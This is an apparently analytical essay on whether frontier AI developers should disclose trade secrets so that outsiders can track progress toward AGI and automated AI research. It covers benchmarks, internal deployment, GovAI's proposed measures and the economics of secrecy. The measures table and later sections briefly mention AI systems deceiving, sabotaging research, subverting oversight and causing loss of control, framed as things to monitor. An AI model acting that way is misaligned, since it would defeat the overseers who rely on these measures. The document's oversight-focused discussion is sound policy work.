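# Disclosing AI Developers' Trade Secrets to Track Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

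## What is being tracked, and what counts as a trade secret

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Tracking progress toward it means keeping an up-to-date estimate of how far off it is and how quickly AI is approaching it. Much of the evidence belongs to a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have commercial reasons to keep this evidence private, and trade secret law gives them some protection when they do.

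The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. This definition and the one above could put the arrival of AGI years apart, because "most tasks" includes manual work, which "intellectual work" leaves out, and outperforming people is a higher bar than matching them. Both definitions also leave open whether a system qualifies if it can only do the work under supervision. A company and a critic could therefore agree on what a system can do but disagree on whether it is AGI.

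### The automation of AI research

Partly for this reason, many proposals track something narrower, the automation of AI research, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held on the subject in July 2025. The report counts as automation any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D), from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems run from end to end. Such automation is easier to identify than AGI, since one can at least ask whether a person or an AI system wrote the code and chose the experiment.

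It also affects how fast everything else advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, which other writers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The paper measures this with *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

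Those conditions may well not hold. The estimates rest on little data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments, or a few tasks that are hard to automate, could hold back the whole process. A sound estimate of *r* requires knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and mostly only the companies know that.

Automation of AI research is a proxy for AGI, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how good a proxy it is. Some thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research could do most other things too. Others expected such a system to need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in biomedicine or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because people who expect fast progress can blame a weakness on poor software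 tools that will soon improve, while people who expect a plateau can say that AI has so far automated only tasks that are easy to specify and check. Better disclosure would not end that disagreement, but the participants agreed that gathering indicators was well worth the effort.

Some indicators also mean less than they appear to. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, holds that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole process would run only five times as fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. In informal polls that October, its staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Yet METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests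 AI models, examined the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving at only about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Someone who had only one of these three figures could badly misjudge the company's progress.

### What outsiders can measure

Without access to a company's records, outsiders rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters rely most heavily on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on this curve is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software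 Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The difficulty since then has been finding tasks that are long enough. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite by a third, to 228 tasks, and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, though only to 31. In March, in a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) acknowledged that none of the tasks ran longer than 30 hours and that the margin of error was often a factor of two in either direction. A different but reasonable choice of curve could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%. Models caught up with the enlarged suite within months, and by the summer METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that the suite could not reliably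 measure horizons above 16 hours.

That warning applied to the old suite. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that, on the longer tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution.

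METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even with longer tasks, benchmarks favour work that a program can grade, and results on one kind of work may not carry over to another. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

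Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks in levels that rise from engineering to experiments, ideas and finally strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for ideas or strategy. A realistic one would need a research group's working material, including its code and records of past experiments. Companies keep that material confidential. Public substitutes may end up in a model's training data, which would expose the model to the test material in advance. So a good outside test of AI research would need some of the information whose disclosure is in dispute.

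The case that benchmarks exaggerate progress depends on company disclosures about as much as the case for alarm does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI at work inside their own companies to argue that models manage far shorter tasks there than the public trend lines imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed internally with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic had not released comparably detailed figures.

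### Models in use before release

A benchmark can only measure a model that the tester can run. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before the public can use it or knows that it exists. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the AI systems relevant to automated research internally, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They think existing reporting laws either cover such uses inadequately or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

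Anthropic let METR see this hidden part between August and October 2026. With unreleased models in the data, scores on Anthropic's own combined benchmark index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models accounted for the speed-up METR described, and the oldest had finished training in July. Outsiders still could not test it in early November.

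The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval around the higher figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But the shape of the trend may matter more than the exact multiple. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at the public models could still defend the view that there was a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. If so, outsiders lacked the data needed to distinguish a one-off gain from an acceleration. METR concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

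Readers of METR's findings cannot check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

### What makes something a trade secret

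Anthropic's explanation comes close to the legal idea of a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives two conditions for a trade secret, whose details vary depending on which American law applies. First, the public must not already know the information, and the company must treat it as a secret, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements. Second, the information must have commercial value because it is secret, and would lose some of that value if a competitor obtained it. On a plain reading, a fact that would only embarrass the company fails the second condition.

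Almost any information can qualify if it meets both requirements. The obvious cases in AI are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself, and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. Hattingh adds a model's architecture, the choice of training data, and compute, the computing work used to train and run the model. Research ideas and business strategies can also qualify, as can knowledge of what does not work, because a record of failed experiments would spare a rival from repeating them.

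The list even includes the fact that a company is pursuing a capability or has reached it. This makes sense because a rival who learns that something is possible knows the research is worth paying for, even without learning the method. It is also the most awkward item on the list for anyone tracking AGI, since they are hoping to learn when a capability has been reached.

An inventor who obtains a patent publishes the invention and receives in exchange an exclusive right to it for a limited term. The owner of a trade secret gets no such right. A rival who makes the same discovery independently may use it, and the protection ends if the secret becomes public. A duty to publish would therefore do little harm to a patent holder, but it could destroy a trade secret entirely. American courts treat trade secrets as property, so compelled publication also raises a constitutional question.

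The law leaves companies room to claim trade secrets too broadly. Hattingh notes that often nobody tests whether something is a trade secret until the question reaches a court. Until then, a company has an incentive to call something a trade secret even when that is doubtful. A company may also be able to withhold information without claiming it is a trade secret. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

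### Who might receive a disclosure

Information can keep its legal status as a trade secret after someone outside the company has seen it, provided that the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. Who receives a disclosure therefore matters a great deal. The possible recipients are the public, a government, rival firms, and an outside auditor (an independent body that uses access to internal information to check a company's claims). Disclosures are seldom intended for rivals, but rivals can read anything that is made public.

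A developer can disclose different information to different recipients, as Anthropic did with its risk report of August 2026. It published one version and gave METR a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up of research from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

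The four positions in the debate differ over which of these recipients should see what. Defenders of secrecy would let the company decide, mainly because they worry about rivals. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Advocates of public disclosure would accept some of that risk in exchange for early warning. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asks companies to announce new capabilities close to the time they notice them. Supporters of confidential reports would send the sensitive figures to a government bound not to publish them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these could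 be totals for the whole industry. Those who favour outside inspection would open the records to an auditor and give the public the auditor's conclusions. Few people hold only one of these views. McCandlish, for example, also cited METR's work at Anthropic as a good illustration of why outside evaluators are worth having.

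## What developers would have to report, and how sensitive each item is

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* is the most detailed proposal for what companies would disclose. In it, Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describe 14 measures that companies could report. Some track how far companies have automated AI research and how quickly AI is improving. Others track oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and control what comes out of it. For each measure, the researchers rate how easily a company could collect the data and how sensitive the results would be.

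| Group | Measure | What it shows | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research benchmarks | Whether AI could do research tasks such as coding or replicating papers | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone against people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests of oversight systems | How often monitoring catches a model under orders to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
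| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How prone models are to deceive, cheat or sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | How fast the compute needed for a fixed score is falling | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
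| Operations | Researchers' use of time | Whether people are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-produced work | Whether human review is keeping up | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Research headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the work, and whether AI widens the gaps between them | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
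| Organisation | Distribution of compute | Whether computing power is moving to AI agents inside the company | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to compute | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Benchmark scores have a low sensitivity rating because a company with good scores will want to advertise them. The main worry is that it will leave out the bad ones. A model with good scores can also do disappointing work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research institute tried six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of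 an employee.

Staff surveys are equally cheap and safe to share, since opinions give a rival little to work with. Conclusions about risk can nevertheless depend heavily on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's conclusion, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model already scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to measure further progress, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

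A survey answer is also hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. If the staff meant that they were working four times as fast, Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace by Redwood's estimate, but far from it by Anthropic's.

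The other survey would ask about specific decisions, perhaps as part of the sign-off for a training run. Staff would record whether an AI system had proposed the options, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or pointed out a risk that changed the decision. Chan and colleagues rate the answers highly sensitive because they would reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. They also suspect that researchers would play down the AI's role to protect their reputations.

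The sensitivity ratings combine several kinds of harm. Compute figures would help competitors. A high defect rate or a run of subversion incidents would mostly alarm customers and the public, although a detailed account of an incident could also expose weaknesses. Permission lists raise security problems. Salary data, one possible gauge of researchers' performance, could cause resentment among colleagues. Embarrassment alone does not make something a trade secret, so a company would probably have a much stronger legal claim over its compute figures than over its defect rate, though their ratings are close.

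### Compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. If reaching the score takes half as many operations as it did a year ago, the fall is 50%, or a twofold gain. To calculate it, a company compares models with different compute budgets, ideally with separate comparisons for training models and running them. It might have to train some models just for the comparison, which could be expensive.

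If AI systems were finding better methods faster than people had, training efficiency should show large and sustained gains. These would be much easier to see if developers reported how long efficiency takes to double, rather than the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed for the same result. In their September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. That is a little over sixfold a year, or an 84% fall in compute. If the pace doubled, the doubling time would drop to about 2.25 months and the yearly gain would be about fortyfold, but the percentage would rise only to 97.5%.

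Efficiency also doesn't measure the best score anyone can achieve. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the record stays at 75%. The figure doesn't identify the cause of a gain either, which might be a better algorithm, better data or a larger training run. Some methods improve efficiency much more at large scale. In one comparison that the GovAI researchers cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company could therefore report better efficiency after scaling up, even if AI had contributed nothing new to its research.

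The sensitivity rating is low to moderate because leading companies might use the figure to sell products and attract staff, while a company that had fallen behind would rather not confirm that.

### Distribution of compute

This measure shows how much of a company's computing power goes to each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, AI agents that work inside the company, and service to customers. The most useful comparison is between internal agents and customers. Suppose customers used 40% of a company's compute both last year and this year, while internal agents' share rose from 10% to 20%. Internal use has gone from a quarter of customer use to half. Ordinary growth would tend to raise both uses together, so the change points to automation.

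A higher ratio is not conclusive, because weak customer demand would also raise it. A breakthrough that made agents more efficient could lower the ratio even as they did more work. Companies would also have to agree on categories. For instance, an agent that writes code for an experiment could count as internal use or as part of the experiment.

Most companies already track compute closely to manage costs. Outsiders can make rough estimates from what companies spend, but Chan and colleagues rate a detailed breakdown of compute as highly sensitive because it shows how much compute a company has compared with its rivals and how productively it does research. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training, the main early stage of training. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers.

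Publishing percentages while keeping the totals private makes such data safer, but a recent example suggests that this protects less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Together, they imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips allocated to this training, which a competitor might well find useful.

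### Capital share

Capital share is the proportion of a company's research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Total research spending includes labour, compute and all other costs. As AI systems take over work from people, compute's share of the budget should rise. The data should be easy to get, since companies already track this spending for tax and budgeting.

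Suppose a company spends $6bn of its $8bn research budget on compute one year, and $12bn of $14bn the next. Its capital share rises from 75% to about 86%, while spending on everything else, including staff, stays at $2bn.

A regulator who saw these accounts would learn that the company had doubled its compute spending without spending more on people. AI agents doing work that would otherwise have required more researchers could explain this, but so could a much larger training run, wasted compute, or paying twice the price for the same amount of compute. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would also need to know how the company distributed its compute and what prices it paid.

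A rival would learn the size of the compute budget and could reasonably guess the scale of the company's next model. It would also learn that the company was not spending much more on staff. If the company published only the percentages, the rival could still estimate the compute budget with more work, by estimating the number of researchers from LinkedIn and the payroll from that. At a capital share of 86%, compute costs about six times as much as everything else, so a guess of $2bn for everything else would lead the rival to the $12bn compute budget. The rival still would not know what the company did with the money, which is why the GovAI researchers rate capital share as only moderately sensitive.

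Capital share is also too coarse for estimating *r*, the returns to research effort, because it combines the compute used for experiments with the compute used to run AI systems as researchers.

### Results and methods

A company can report a gain without revealing the method behind it. For example, it could say that it now needs half the compute to reach the same score without disclosing the training technique, which a rival could copy. The result alone has some value to a rival, but the rival would still have to work out how to achieve it.

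None of the 14 measures requires a company to disclose a training method, and about half require only results. A company can report benchmark scores, compute efficiency, capital share, staff surveys and headcounts as a few numbers. It can do the same for the rate of defects and the number and severity of subversion incidents if it withholds the details. The distribution of compute and the survey of high-stakes decisions are harder to share safely because even a summary reveals something about the company's priorities. This helps explain why they are the only two measures rated high.

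The sensitivity of several other measures depends more on the level of detail than on the subject. A permission list that names every system an AI agent can enter would help an attacker, while a statement that AI systems cannot change production code on their own would give away very little. Similarly, reporting how researchers spend their time in broad categories is fairly harmless, but a fine breakdown could reveal what a company is working on.

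Results alone often leave the cause of progress unclear. For example, Anthropic tracked its models, including Mythos Preview, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimate that the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 counting from the release of Opus 4.5, or 4.28 counting from Opus 4.6. The paper suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a larger model, in which case the jump might be temporary. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. A forecaster would draw different conclusions depending on whether the jump came from better research methods, a one-off increase in model size or benchmarks that overstated the model's ability.

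Some proposals therefore cover more. In a report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls on companies to publish how much each part of development, including algorithms, data and the different stages of training, contributed to their progress. It also wants them to publish what data they train on and how capabilities improve as they put more resources into reinforcement learning. This information would answer many of the questions that the Mythos figures leave open, but it would also reveal much more about companies' methods than anything on GovAI's list. IFP thinks the major companies already understand most of the general science, though it accepts that some cutting-edge breakthroughs may be less suitable for publication. It does not recommend making such disclosure compulsory.

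### Two other lists

The GovAI list is for measuring automation. Two other papers from 2026 propose lists that overlap with it but differ because they serve different purposes.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, mainly to get evidence that companies use their models safely. The questions apply to any model that a company uses for sensitive internal work such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. Some repeat GovAI's requests, including those for benchmark scores and the share of compute for internal models. The new items include how far a company's internal models differ in capability from its public ones, and whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or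 days.

The question about the gap between internal and public models is particularly helpful for tracking AGI because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. A company could answer in general terms, for example by saying that an internal model is a large advance in hacking, without explaining how it built the model.

Charnock and colleagues make this question one of four that companies should answer first, because they think the benefits are large and the drawbacks small. The other three are which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, what safety measures it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last also gives some indication of automation. None of the four is about compute. Charnock and colleagues worry that compute figures could reveal a new training run long before the model's release and could push rivals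 to speed up. If a summary would not prevent this, they would have companies send the details to regulators or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

They also considered asking for the length of the tasks that companies give to internal models, but decided it was a lower priority. That may be right for judging safety, but it seems unfortunate for tracking progress, because Naam relied on this kind of data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress.

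The September paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, asks what would show that an intelligence explosion was likely or had begun. Its requests fall under three headings:

- The likelihood of an explosion. Companies would report how far compute, data, stubborn tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back their progress. They would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.
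- Its onset. Companies would report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, for instance through improvements in algorithmic efficiency.
- Oversight and loss of control. Companies would report how they decide to widen the internal use of AI researchers, what part those systems play in high-stakes decisions, who oversees them, and any incidents.

The second and third headings largely repeat GovAI's measures. The first goes further, and the part about testing ideas on small models before using them on large ones could matter a great deal. If useful tests have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not set off an explosion, because compute would run short. Compute would be a much weaker obstacle if small tests remain a good guide. Chan and colleagues say that settling the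 question requires more data.

Much of that data would have to come from the companies, and some of it is probably valuable to competitors. A rival would want to know, for example, how small an experiment can be and still predict what works at full scale. This could be one reason the September paper directs its requests to governments and outside auditors. All three papers allow for confidential reporting of the most sensitive items.

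### What companies already publish

Some companies have begun to release their own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives as the reason that public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but only evidence from inside a company can show whether AI is speeding up development. However, each company measures something different.

On an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. The GovAI researchers cite this figure as evidence of how widely developers have adopted AI, but it covers all new code at Google, only some of which is for AI research. It also measures volume, which is a weak guide to productivity. According to a guess in a post on the Redwood Research blog, even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce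 a lot of code with little value. The share of AI-written code is not among GovAI's 14 measures.

Anthropic has published a similar figure for code, but its newer index measures work. By that index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The September paper describes this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision, and puts the March figure at 1%. This measure is closer to what most people mean by automation. However, it depends on who decides whether Claude led a piece of work, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Redwood Research blog that any "fraction of work done by AIs" also ignores how AI changes what a company does. For example, Claude's share could rise without any researcher doing less if it ran thousands of minor experiments that nobody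 would previously have bothered with.

OpenAI's main claim, announced in September 2026, is that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could have this ability while doing hardly any of the company's research.

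OpenAI therefore added several figures on how much its staff use AI. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed task still adds a workday to the total. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

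These figures can't be used to rank the three companies, even if each one is perfectly accurate, because they measure different things. If agents work 3.1 days for every human day, they account for about 76% of the time spent on research at OpenAI. Anthropic's 26% counts work that Claude led rather than hours, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI has automated three times as much. Google's 50% measures something else again and comes from an earlier period than the other two.

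The companies' safety frameworks have the same problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the pace of progress, and is reached when one year brings as much progress as two years at the 2018 to 2024 rate. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on how much help researchers get, and is set at the equivalent of giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could pass one threshold well before the other.

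Common definitions would help, and OpenAI has taken a small step toward them. It sorted its agents' work using a public classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. If Anthropic and Google sorted their agents' work the same way, outsiders could at least compare which parts of research each company had delegated. OpenAI wants all companies, including itself, to be required to track this sort of progress publicly, although it also expects to withhold some proprietary information.

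### What the measures could miss

Even with common definitions and honest reporting, many of the 14 measures would record automation only after it has happened. The GovAI researchers acknowledge this, and say there may be much less time to respond once the measures look worrying. Benchmark scores give earlier notice, but it is hard to predict from them how much automation will follow or when.

The percentage of AI research done by AI is also harder to interpret if a single human task holds up everything else. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, the whole process can run at most 20 times as fast as before. If AI then takes over the last 5%, that limit disappears. A regulator tracking the percentage would see a rise of five points, smaller than many earlier rises, just as progress was about to accelerate sharply.

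Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. The share of AI-written code could keep rising without much effect until reviewers caught up or the company decided it needed less human review.

Headcount could be misleading for the same reason. As long as some tasks still require people, AI makes the people who do them more valuable, so a company may keep hiring researchers until shortly before it can do without them. A drop in headcount would probably come too late to be a useful signal.

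The tasks most likely to stay with humans are setting the direction of research and approving important steps. If so, the removal of this last bottleneck would be easiest to see in the permission lists, which would show that AI systems no longer needed approval, and in the survey of high-stakes decisions, which would show AI systems starting to make the choices. A company could report its permission lists in fairly general terms, but the survey is one of the two items that Chan and colleagues expect companies to guard most closely.

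## The firms' case for secrecy

OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it withheld them because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for withholding details of GPT-4. *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023) quotes him as saying that "it is simply a competitive environment" and reports that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. In an interview with The Verge, partly reproduced on downes.ca, Sutskever said that producing GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time. A rival with a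 full description could have skipped much of that work.

OpenAI has largely kept to this policy. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has not disclosed how much data it trained the model on or the exact hardware it used.

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has made the commercial argument in a court challenge to a California law on training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a later filing, in which xAI complains that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". McCandlish used much the same image to defend Anthropic's redactions. According to Mondaq, xAI argues that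 developers invest heavily in finding good data sources that their competitors aren't using. A competitor who could read a list of those sources would benefit from that search for free.

### Why it is hard to sell a discovery

In principle, a company could share its discoveries by selling them instead of publishing them. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why this market works badly. Buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and once they have it, they no longer need to pay. If a sale does go through, the first buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and pass it on.

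Legal protection helps, but Arrow thought it could only be partial. It is hard to define where one piece of information ends and another begins. Using a discovery productively tends to reveal at least part of it, and employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Suppose an AI company plans a training run that needs $1bn of compute, and its researchers find a method that gets the same result with a third as much. The method would save the company about $667m. A rival that learned the method would save the same amount on a similar run.

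The company might offer to sell the method for $400m, which would leave both sides better off. But any seller can promise a threefold saving, so the rival will want to know how the method works. If the company explains enough to convince the rival's engineers, they may well be able to build it themselves. A confidentiality agreement would help but be hard to enforce, because the rival could say that its researchers had found the method independently, which trade secret law allows.

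Now suppose the discovery cost the company $300m, including failed experiments. If the method stays secret, the company comes out $367m ahead on its first run and the rival still pays $1bn. If the method becomes public immediately, the company is still $367m ahead, but the rival is $667m ahead, so paying for the research has put the company at a $300m disadvantage. If the two then compete on price, most of the saving will probably go to customers, and the company may never recover what it spent. Each company would then do better to wait for someone else to do the research.

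The rival could also keep its $1bn budget and get results that would previously have cost $3bn. For a company trying to stay ahead, that is probably worse than the rival cutting its costs.

The company's remaining option is to keep the discovery secret and profit from using it. AI companies mostly do this, selling access to their models while keeping their training methods secret. Arrow recognised the option but thought it wasteful. Once a method exists, one company's use of it doesn't stop others from using it too, so society gains most if everybody can use it free of charge. If four rivals each spend $1bn on a run that could have cost $333m, secrecy wastes about $2.7bn of compute. Private research therefore needs some protection, on Arrow's argument, but that protection also has a downside for society.

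How much a company loses by disclosing a method also depends on how long it could have kept its advantage. One estimate is that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. A rival improving at that rate would need about seven months to match a threefold gain on its own, though the company would presumably have improved further by then. Disclosure would hurt the company badly during those months but much less afterwards.

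### Why companies do not simply volunteer the facts

None of this explains why a company would keep its progress secret as well as its methods. A well-known argument in economics predicts that it would disclose its progress.

In a simple model, many AI companies have scores for progress toward AGI, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, but investors don't, so they value each company at the score they expect it to have. If every company stays silent, investors assume 50. Any company above 50 can then raise its value by publishing its score, so those companies publish. The silent companies now average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The average falls to 12.5, and so on until only a company at zero has nothing to gain. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, investors come to treat silence as the worst possible news,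 so every company discloses without any law requiring it.

Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, credits the result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who reached it independently in 1981. The result assumes that disclosure costs the company nothing and that outsiders know the company has the information. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* adds that the published figure must be truthful, for instance because an auditor checks it or investors could sue over a false one. AI companies often don't meet all of these conditions.

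In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens if disclosure has a cost. The cost may be the expense of checking the figure, or a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when rivals, customers or regulators act on what it has disclosed. A company now publishes only if its score, minus the cost, is at least as high as the value investors give to silent companies. The company at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

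threshold − cost = average score of the companies below the threshold

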